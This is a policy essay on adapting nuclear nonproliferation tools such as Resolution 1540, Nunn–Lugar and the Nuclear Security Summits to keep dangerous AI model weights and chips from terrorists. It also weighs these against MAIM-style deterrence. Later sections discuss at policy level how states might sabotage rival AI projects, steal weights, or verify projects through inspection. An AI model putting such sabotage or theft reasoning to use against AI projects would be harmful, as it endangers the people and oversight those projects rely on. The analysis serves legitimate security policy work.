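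The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals but bars them from transferring such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The other members promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA inspections. The ban on transfers covers terrorist groups, but the treaty doesn't require governments to guard their uranium against thieves or to make it a crime for a private citizen to seek a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

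The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped against terrorists indirectly, since fewer nuclear-armed states means fewer places to steal from. Three other efforts addressed theft, smuggling and terrorism more directly. Under the Nunn–Lugar program, the United States paid to secure the remains of the Soviet arsenal from 1991. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. At four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, world leaders pledged to improve the security of nuclear material.

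### A law for every state

President George W. Bush called for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors in a 2003 speech at the UN, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Existing law had gaps because the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties had different members and rules, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains. An American-led scheme to intercept suspicious shipments was voluntary and open only to invited countries. The exposure of Khan's network early in 2004 made the problem more urgent, because many of its private suppliers had broken no clear law.

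The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, about seven months after Bush's speech. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state when it finds a threat to international peace.

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids states to support any non-state actor that tries to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons, and against helping or financing anyone who tries. To control the materials needed for these weapons, states must account for and guard them, police borders, and regulate exports, including goods that only pass through their ports.

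Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that this includes an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without permission. The definition is better for this purpose than "rogue actor" because governments didn't have to agree on who is a terrorist, which UN members have never done, and because it covers suppliers as well as users. Its weakness is that it excludes the governments of pariah states, so the resolution restrains North Korea's purchases only through the export controls it requires of other states.

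A committee of all 15 Security Council members monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540, with help from a group of experts. The committee can't impose sanctions, but it receives reports from governments and matches states that need help with those that offer it.

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report under Resolution 1540, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. Only 48 had produced a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution's main duties. Submitting a report is much easier than having customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part.

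The resolution calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws, but governments disagree about what those words mean. The Stimson Center notes that the committee's experts can't advise a country unless it asks. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide, but none appeared. A later survey went to the official contacts in 105 countries. Only 34 replied, and many of them were unsure what their job involved.

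Malaysia, where Khan's network had made centrifuge parts, is a more encouraging example, though a slow one. It passed a broad law on strategic exports in 2010, six years after the resolution. That law is the basis for its 2025 permits for American AI chips, so a duty the Council wrote with nuclear smugglers in mind has also helped against chip smuggling.

### Who gave the Council the right

Resolution 1540 bound 191 countries, though only the 15 members of the Security Council voted on it. A treaty would have bound only the states that joined it. The Council had made general law in this way only once before, after the attacks of September 2001. India agreed that the matter was urgent but objected to the Council both defining the rules and monitoring compliance, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the resolution's Chapter VII wording might later be used to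 justify force. Britain and the United States replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

Many states also wanted Resolution 1540 to include more on disarmament. The Security Council's five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and could veto any rule that affected them, so they were keeping their own arsenals while asking other states to accept controls.

Supporters of the resolution answered that a treaty could take years to negotiate. Speed would matter even more for AI, since open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. But the committee depends on governments' cooperation, and a government that resents a rule has less reason to spend money on carrying it out.

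The same complaint would apply at least as strongly to an AI resolution, because the United States and China have vetoes and are home to nearly all the leading AI companies. Countries without such companies could suspect that a rule about terrorists was meant to protect those companies from competition. At the Council's meeting in August 2025, Pakistan warned that groups of exporting countries must avoid "cartelization", and China called for an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology.

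### A Resolution 1540 for AI

Resolution 1540 already requires every state to make it a crime for terrorists to attempt to develop biological weapons, and that includes using an AI model to develop a pathogen. It also requires controls on technology that is on national control lists and could be used to design or make such weapons. On a broad reading, this might cover chips and model weights, but governments could easily reject that interpretation. Pakistan said in 2004 that states outside the exporters' groups need not accept lists drawn up by those groups. The resolution does not cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

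The Stimson Center has proposed learning from Resolution 1540 when setting rules for cyberspace. It sees value in the 1540 Committee's checklist, which turned general duties into specific measures, and in assistance that also helps a country's development. Its study contains no draft rules for AI models, but the 2004 resolution can be adapted to them fairly directly.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | AI counterpart | What it would require |
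|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons | Give them no dangerous model weights and no large supply of AI chips | An agreed test for which models are dangerous |
| Make it a crime to acquire or traffic in the weapons, or to help someone do so | Make it a crime to steal or traffic in the weights of those models | Exemptions for authorised research, and police who can investigate the thefts |
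| Account for sensitive materials and guard them | Register advanced chips and protect weights from terrorists and insiders | Inspectors, and a security standard that rises as hacking tools improve |
| Control exports, transit and end users | License the resale and transit of chips, and check customers who rent them in bulk | Trained customs officers and cooperation from cloud companies |
| No equivalent | Test the most capable models before developers publish their weights | A testing institute that rival states trust |

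The last row matters most, because a law against trafficking in weights would achieve little if a company could lawfully publish equally capable ones. The resolution would therefore need something like the virologist red line, and it would have to apply to every country, since a developer or a website could move to one without such a law. The eight states that have never reported under Resolution 1540 are a small problem for controlling uranium, because few of them have any, but they could be a bigger problem for controlling model weights, which anyone can host.

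An AI resolution would need nine votes and no veto. At the August 2025 meeting, Algeria's delegate said that AI had intensified the threat of non-state actors getting weapons of mass destruction. South Korea's delegate wanted the committee to consider whether its checklist, last revised in 2017, still fitted current technology. Russia's delegate rejected "artificially introducing" subjects such as digital development and information security into the committee's work. Supporters would probably have to persuade Russia to accept a separate body.

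The 1540 Committee would be poorly placed to take on new duties. It failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events, including some on synthetic pathogens, and accused China of blocking the programme with false claims about how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Members did agree on a programme for 2026, which the UK government welcomed in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. The committee must finish a full review of the resolution by December 2027, during which governments could raise AI.

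### How the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons

A law has limited effect if a government can't afford to carry it out. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left about 30,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries, along with some 40,000 tons of chemical weapons. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help transport, secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that spending on this and related programmes around the world had grown to about $1.65 billion a year by 2013.

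The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the Pentagon's part of the Nunn–Lugar program, kept a public tally. The final version appears in DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022).

| Result | By May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 |
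| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 |
| Trainloads of warheads moved to safer storage or dismantling | 616 | 829 |
| Warhead storage sites with improved security | 24 | 24 |
| Biological laboratories secured | 47 | 82 |

The figures for trainloads, storage sites and laboratories are more relevant to terrorism than the most impressive ones, such as those for submarines, which terrorists could not realistically have stolen. Also relevant is that the programme helped more than 22,000 former weapons scientists find civilian work, since unpaid scientists might otherwise have sold their knowledge. A related international centre for scientists received about $1.5 billion for work in Russia, according to DTRA (2022).

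Nobody can count the thefts that this work prevented. Small thefts did happen, and in December 1994 police in Prague seized almost 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. But no terrorist group is known to have obtained a Soviet warhead.

### Project Sapphire

The programme's first big removal of nuclear material was from Kazakhstan, where a metal plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk held highly enriched uranium from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, was the first US official to learn of it. In March 1994 Weber visited the plant with Elwood Gift, a nuclear engineer, and they took samples that a laboratory in Tennessee analysed.

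The National Security Archive (2014), which published declassified records of the operation, describes what followed. In October a team of 31 Americans arrived in secret. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for about a month, and packed the uranium into 448 shipping containers. On 20 and 21 November two military transport aircraft flew it to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and trucks carried it on to Tennessee, where workers were to dilute it until it was useless for a bomb.

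The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives the amount as 581 kg. At 90 per cent enrichment, this would contain about 523 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 21 of the IAEA's significant quantities. American officials believed that Iran and Iraq were searching the region for such material.

The operation succeeded because Kazakhstan wanted to get rid of the uranium and Russia, which reportedly knew about the plan, didn't obstruct it. The uranium was also all in one place, so flying it out left none in Ust-Kamenogorsk to steal.

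### Why Russia ended the cooperation

Russia was poor in the early 1990s. According to an American embassy cable from July 1994, workers at two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months. By 2012 Russia could pay for its own security and no longer wanted to be seen as an aid recipient. That October it refused to renew the main agreement. In June 2013 a narrower agreement replaced it, keeping most of the nuclear security work but ending joint dismantling of missiles, bombers and chemical weapons.

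Russia annexed Crimea the following March. At a meeting in Moscow in December 2014, Russian officials ended most of the remaining cooperation, including joint work at eight sites that held weapons-usable material and belonged to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Reif (2015), in *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*, adds that Congress voted the same month to withhold the $92.3 million requested for such work in Russia. The United States had also cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, according to *The Real Nuclear Nightmare When It Comes to U.S.-Russian Ties*.

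Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that Russian politics could no longer tolerate the message that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". Rosatom said it would resume cooperation only on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect". Some of this was pride, but Russia had a fair point about equality. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* reports that in the 1990s Russian experts found a serious bug in US-supplied accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the records. Fixing it helped both countries.

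The US Energy Department said Russia would pay for the upgrades at the eight sites, so the end of joint work didn't necessarily leave them unprotected. But American experts could no longer see whether Russia had paid.

### A Nunn–Lugar programme for chips and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Nunn–Lugar when they argue that the United States should urge China to safeguard its AI chips. China is unlikely to accept similar aid because it is rich, makes its own chips and already suspects American ones of containing hidden controls. It would be even less willing than Russia was in 2014 to accept American money and inspectors. No Chinese developer would let American engineers help secure its model weights, because those engineers would learn how to get past the security.

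The programme would suit smaller countries better. The United States, or a group of wealthy states, could pay for customs officers, chip registers and surprise inspections in the places smugglers send servers through. They could also give smaller developers the isolated storage and outside security testing they can't afford. In return, the host government would let inspectors check the results. The funding would have to continue for many years, because a register is useless once people stop updating it.

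An AI company that runs out of money is the closest parallel to the plant in Kazakhstan. Its security staff may leave before its creditors decide what to do with the servers, and a court might treat the weights as an asset to sell to the highest bidder. An emergency fund could pay the guards and engineers, and cover the cost of moving the weights to a secure site and erasing other copies. Governments would first need a law that let them override an ordinary bankruptcy sale.

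Such a fund couldn't reproduce the certainty of Project Sapphire, because inspectors can weigh uranium before and after a flight but can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. There would also be much less time to act. About eight months passed between Weber's visit and the airlift. At the recent pace of open-weight releases, an equivalent of an ordinary closed model might become free to download before an eight-month operation to secure that model was finished. The fund, the legal powers and the team would therefore have to be in place in advance.

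An exchange between equals would be more realistic with China. Each side could share methods for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, filtering training data or detecting tampering with a server, without giving the other access to its models. The software bug shows why the stronger party might benefit too. But some methods for finding weaknesses also help attackers, so each government would want to choose carefully what to share.

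### Pledges in front of other leaders

In 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, with 47 countries represented. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

The summits relied on voluntary pledges rather than a treaty. Each leader brought a national pledge, which diplomats nicknamed a "house gift". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint commitments, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and transport security. This let willing countries go further without waiting for everyone to agree, and leaders had a reason to keep their pledges because they would have to face each other again in two years.

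Voluntary pledges to give up nuclear material depended on relations between the governments involved. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, about 234 kg in total, and shipped out the last of it days before the Seoul summit in March 2012. Belarus made a similar promise but suspended it in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions over the Belarusian government's treatment of the opposition.

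At the final summit, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. More than a dozen countries had given up the last of their highly enriched uranium. The 3.8 tons was less than 1 per cent of the world's stock. Most of that stock is in military hands, and the summits barely addressed it. But the tonnage understates the benefit, because a lightly guarded research reactor is an easier target than a missile base.

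Russia attended the first three summits but stayed away from the fourth. Its foreign ministry complained that a limited group of states was using the process to steer international organisations such as the IAEA. Without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear stockpiles, leaders could do little about the biggest stores of material. Even in 2014, when Russia still attended, only 35 of the 53 participating countries joined the most ambitious joint commitment, which was to follow the IAEA's security recommendations and accept periodic outside review. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

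Some results outlasted the summits. In May 2016, after enough countries had ratified it, an amendment to the main treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material took effect, legally requiring its members to protect civilian material inside their borders. Officials formed a contact group to continue the work, and several countries kept the training centres they had promised. But leaders no longer had to account for their pledges in person, and the removals of nuclear material had depended heavily on their attention.

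### What an AI gift basket would contain

AI already has summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid reaching them. Each company could choose its own limits, and some missed the deadline for publishing them.

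Ukraine's pledge was much easier to check, because it only required confirming that the uranium had left the country. An AI pledge should have a result that is as easy to check. A government could promise to register every server above a certain size by the next summit, or to require all its DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. A developer could promise to move every copy of its best models' weights off staff laptops by a given date and let an outside firm confirm it.

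The most useful joint commitment would come from the companies that publish capable models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They could agree to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and to give testers a version of each model with its refusals removed at least 60 days before publishing the weights. That would require a testing institute that Chinese companies accept, and a promise that companies could publish any model that passed, so that the wait didn't become an indefinite ban.

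The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is much weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing warnings could be valuable, since a method that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. But because the signatories promised testing only "where appropriate", nobody at the next meeting would be able to establish whether one of them had broken that promise.

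### Do rivals want the same thing?

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. This is only modest evidence that they don't care about terrorists having AI, because the text covers AI safety in general, and a government might dislike its wording or its French sponsorship. Still, the declaration has so few obligations that they could have signed it without giving up much.

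There is better evidence from history that rivals can cooperate on this kind of threat. Russia and China voted for Resolution 1540. The United States and Russia kept removing highly enriched uranium from other countries after Russia annexed Crimea. In December 2018, during their trade war, the United States and China helped move about a kilogram of it from a research reactor in northern Nigeria back to China, which had supplied it. Russian specialists took part, and a Russian aircraft flew the uranium out. Militants were active in the region, and none of the three governments wanted them to get the uranium.

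The Nigerian operation was small and specific, and it did not hurt China's commercial interests. Broader arrangements have been more fragile. The United States and Russia jointly led a partnership of nearly 90 countries against nuclear terrorism from 2006, but suspended its official work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both still wanted to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, but the war mattered more to them.

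Two countries can also want the same result without both benefiting from a particular measure to achieve it. Suppose that a ban on publishing certain models would spare the United States and China 10 units of expected harm each. It would also do 2 units of harm to American companies and 12 to Chinese companies, which publish more of their best models. The ban would prevent 20 units of harm and cause 14, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the United States would gain 8 units and China would lose 2, so China would refuse. The United States could persuade China by offering it something worth between 2 and 8 units.

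Under Nunn–Lugar, the United States paid much of the bill for securing Russian warheads, even though Russia also wanted to keep them from terrorists. China doesn't need money, but it might want access to better chips. The United States could offer some access in exchange for limits on open-weight models, at the risk of strengthening a competitor. Or it could choose a measure that requires China to give up less, such as filtering virology out of training data.

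The great powers' shared interest is strongest for pathogens, which spread across borders no matter who releases them. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because many ransomware gangs avoid Russian victims, which gives the Russian government less reason to stop them, and a state may not consider another country's hackers its problem. China also has reasons unrelated to AI to avoid a confrontation with North Korea. The premise that all great powers want rogue actors disarmed is therefore more likely to hold for terrorists than for pariah states.

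Direct contacts between the United States and China have so far produced little on terrorism, and competition between the two countries has taken up most of the discussion. At talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no joint measures. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is useful but concerns their own arsenals. Talks in July 2026 reportedly turned to the dispute over distillation.

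Countries can also discuss AI elsewhere in the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He is due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading.

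A year is very little time to agree on a framework for every AI risk, and governments disagree about many of those risks for reasons unrelated to terrorism. The Security Council could pass a narrow rule in that time if its permanent members wanted one, since Resolution 1540 took about seven months from Bush's speech to the vote. A requirement to test models for expert-level virology skills before publishing them would be a better candidate than a general code, because it is specific and addresses a threat from which no government expects to gain.

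## Whether deterrence and nonproliferation support each other

The case for keeping AI from terrorists holds even without MAIM, because a small group could do serious harm with a capable model and threats would have little effect on some of these groups. Even if no government were pursuing superintelligence, an apocalyptic cult could still download a model that could help it with virology.

MAIM affects how tight security should be. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a superpower may be able to steal a company's weights, partly because they expect a sealed project to alarm its rivals. Someone who thinks MAIM is unworkable no longer has that reason to stop short of full protection, though full protection would still be expensive and mean losing foreign researchers. Rejecting deterrence therefore doesn't weaken the case for nonproliferation, and it strengthens the case for protecting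 weights.

MAIM would be harder to sustain without nonproliferation. In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues already ask states to stop chip smuggling, because MAIM depends on destabilising AI staying with rational actors. Yet they tell readers who finish that chapter that they have read the paper's principal idea and could skip to the conclusion. Two great powers with a few enormous datacentres each could perhaps deter each other regardless of what terrorists had. But deterrence gets harder when many actors can build something that threatens a great power. Going from two projects to ten raises the number of pairs of rivals who might misread each other from one to 45.

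*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states could check an agreement to limit AI research. It explains that, in most plausible cases, anyone who wanted to automate the forbidden research secretly would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The paper therefore recommends preventing the spread of such models as a second line of defence. MAIM is vulnerable to the same evasion, since automated AI research is the main activity it is meant to deter. A pariah state with a stolen model and a smuggled cluster could start a project that no rival knew about.

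Deterrence needs only part of what nonproliferation is meant to achieve, because a model that can help make a virus but can't do AI research would not undermine MAIM in this way.

### What each contributes to the other

Hendrycks and his co-authors put chip tracking under nonproliferation, but it may do more for deterrence. A threatening project needs thousands of chips, which are much easier to trace than a small group's 24 chips. If a country has bought 100,000 chips and its declared datacentres hold 70,000, its rivals know to look for the other 30,000.

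Inspections can also prevent unnecessary sabotage. If inspectors find that a large datacentre serves only ordinary customers, rivals have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments.

This can calm both sides only if both are open to inspection. The June version of the Chip Security Act covers exported chips and exempts those inside the United States, so Beijing would learn nothing from it about American projects. The Act would also not cover chips China makes itself. Washington would therefore see only part of China's computing power, and China would have a reason to hide the rest.

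Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could lead states to let each other inspect their AI projects. Governments won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and a project that rivals can inspect is less likely to be attacked out of suspicion. The argument is plausible, but neither the United States nor China has yet offered the other such access.

Deterrence could help nonproliferation by slowing the race, which would leave more time to build safeguards. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that deterrence and cooperation may make each other more valuable, because deterrence provides time and cooperation raises the chance of finding solutions in any given period. Suppose researchers working separately have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable way to keep a dangerous ability out of open-weight models, and cooperation raises this to 20 per cent. Extending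 the time from two years to four would raise their overall chance from 19 to 34 per cent without cooperation, and from 36 to 59 per cent with it.

But MAIM would mostly delay dangers that don't exist yet. It is meant to stop bids for dominance, while models can help terrorists long before they can give a state dominance. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would stay in circulation. *Against racing to AGI* also points out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving, so existing abilities would keep getting cheaper even if the largest projects stopped.

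### Locking up weights while staying vulnerable

Deterrence works only if rivals can see and damage a project, while nonproliferation calls for good security. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax" and treat this as one reason sabotage is feasible. They also want states to avoid hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the same lax security could let in a criminal or a disgruntled employee.

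The proposal would reconcile deterrence and nonproliferation through security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. This works only while superpowers are far more capable than terrorists, and AI is already narrowing that gap in hacking.

A company can protect its model weights very well and still have a project that is vulnerable to sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need access to the weights. An attacker can cut a datacentre's power or damage its cooling without copying any files, and a powerful state could block a rival's supply of advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* models its proposed understanding against fortifying datacentres on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Such an agreement could forbid burying datacentres deep underground and still let companies restrict who has access to the weights.

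But strong security would rule out some of the mildest forms of sabotage. Quietly corrupting a training run usually requires a hacker or an insider with access to the company's systems, and the measures that protect weights would often stop them too. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may be able to fix their own software flaws so well that even states struggle to hack them. If rivals could not use other forms of sabotage either, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, and a mistake about what a datacentre was doing could lead to nuclear escalation. Better security would also make spying harder, so MAIM would need to rely more on inspections.

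### Stolen copies and sabotage tools

When spies steal a model's weights, they create another copy that could leak. Suppose each holder of a model has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If three foreign intelligence agencies have copies as well as the developer, the chance of at least one leak rises from 3 to about 11 per cent. Even if the developer then cut its own risk to 1 per cent, the total would still be almost 10 per cent.

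Hendrycks and Khoja give a reason to tolerate some theft. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, making theft impossible could be dangerous too.

But stealing weights is a poor way to monitor a project. Weights show what the model could do on the day of the theft, but not whether the company has started to automate its research or how fast it is progressing. Staff messages and records of the company's chip use would reveal more about that, and a terrorist could do much less with them. The example escalation ladder in the 2025 paper already puts spying on developers' communications on the lowest rung and stealing weights one rung higher, with covert sabotage. Governments could agree to treat weight theft as a more serious provocation than ordinary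 espionage, though they would have trouble enforcing this.

Sabotage tools can spread too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at hacking AI projects so they don't have to bomb them. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) notes that offensive cyber tools are fairly cheap and that their use is easy to deny. The paper considers it plausible that a non-state actor could one day build an AI agent for such attacks without a state's help. Stealing one from a government would be easier still, as the Shadow Brokers' theft of NSA hacking tools showed.

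Using a sabotage tool can also let others obtain it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers far outside the enrichment plant, and security researchers analyzed its code. But it did little harm to those computers because its makers had designed it for particular equipment. A tool that subtly corrupts AI training would likewise be of little use for shutting down a hospital.

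That reply doesn't cover tools for attacking power plants and cooling systems, which many civilian sites also use. It is even weaker for a general hacking model, which can attack a wide range of targets. A government could limit the danger by reporting flaws in civilian equipment to the manufacturers and keeping only flaws specific to AI projects. Rivals couldn't easily check that it had done so, because revealing the flaws it kept would make them useless.

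### Chip controls and Chinese cooperation

Nonproliferation needs China's help, but the United States uses chip controls mainly to hold China back. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to settle the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

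The two governments stayed in contact after the rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen three days later, although the dispute over chips remained unresolved. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

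Talks in September had followed a similar pattern. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), yet loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests that week (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

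Chip controls have therefore not prevented agreements that require little of either side. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that an alert system only requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. A ban on publishing expert-virologist models would be a much bigger concession for China, whose leading companies publish their models' weights. Beijing might refuse such a ban even without chip controls, but the controls give it another reason to see American safety proposals as attempts to hold it back.

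The November rule could also strain relations with countries that chips pass through. Malaysia and Singapore are on its list, but their customs officers would have to catch a shipment on its way to North Korea. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Other governments without leading AI companies may well agree.

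One way to reduce the conflict is to separate the record of who has chips from the limits on how many China may buy. China could then help keep chips from terrorists while still opposing the limits. But the United States could use the record to enforce the limits, so China would want guarantees about who could see the record and for what purpose.

Cooperation also matters to deterrence. Former American officials say that safety talks give Washington insight into China's AI progress and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If chip controls or threats of sabotage ended the talks, the United States would know less about the projects it was trying to deter. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether states should pursue deterrence at all, partly because the hostility deterrence creates could undermine most cooperation.

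### When a stolen model leaks

Suppose that a Chinese intelligence agency steals the weights of an unreleased American model to find out whether the company is close to automating AI research. The company has met the proposal's security standard, which would have stopped a terrorist but was never meant to stop China. The agency tests the model and finds that it still needs a lot of human help with research, so Beijing decides against sabotage. A month after the theft, a contractor at the agency who believes that everyone should have access to AI posts the weights online. (The same thing could happen with a Chinese model and an American contractor.)

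Deterrence has not failed in this case, since nobody made a bid for dominance and better information made an attack less likely. But nonproliferation has failed at both the company and the agency. The proposal calls for AI companies to guard against ideological insiders, yet it sets no such standard for the spy agencies that steal from them.

| Stage | What deterrence would prescribe | What nonproliferation would prescribe |
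|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Give China some way to see what the project is doing | Prevent anyone from copying the weights, including a state |
| While the agency has the copy | Test the model before deciding on sabotage | Isolate the copy, limit who can reach it and delete it after testing |
| After the leak | Convince Washington that Beijing did not publish the weights deliberately | Warn other governments and the organisations most at risk |

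The two sets of advice are compatible once the agency has stolen the weights, but before then they conflict unless China can learn enough without a copy. The company could let inspectors run agreed tests on its own machines, or let an AI system examine the project and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this kind of AI inspection speculative. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. Chinese officials might therefore distrust a reassuring result and still want the weights to run their own tests.

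The harm from the leak depends partly on how soon the public would have had a similar model anyway. If the company had planned to sell access two months after the theft, and open-weight models would have matched it six months after that, the leak would give terrorists an unprotected copy seven months early. A successful ban on publishing such models would have kept them from terrorists for longer, so the same leak would do more harm.

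The alert system the United States proposed could help defenders use the first few days after a leak, but Beijing would have to admit the theft to explain how the leak happened. Beijing would be more likely to use the system if the two governments had agreed in advance that a prompt warning would reduce the penalty. That agreement might make theft slightly more attractive, but an early warning could give hospitals and DNA synthesis companies time to prepare.

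If the leaked model could automate AI research, the leak would threaten deterrence too. A pariah state with enough unregistered chips could use the model to start the kind of project MAIM is supposed to prevent, and China and the United States would both need to find those chips quickly. They would have a much better chance if they had kept reliable chip records before the leak and were willing to share them.
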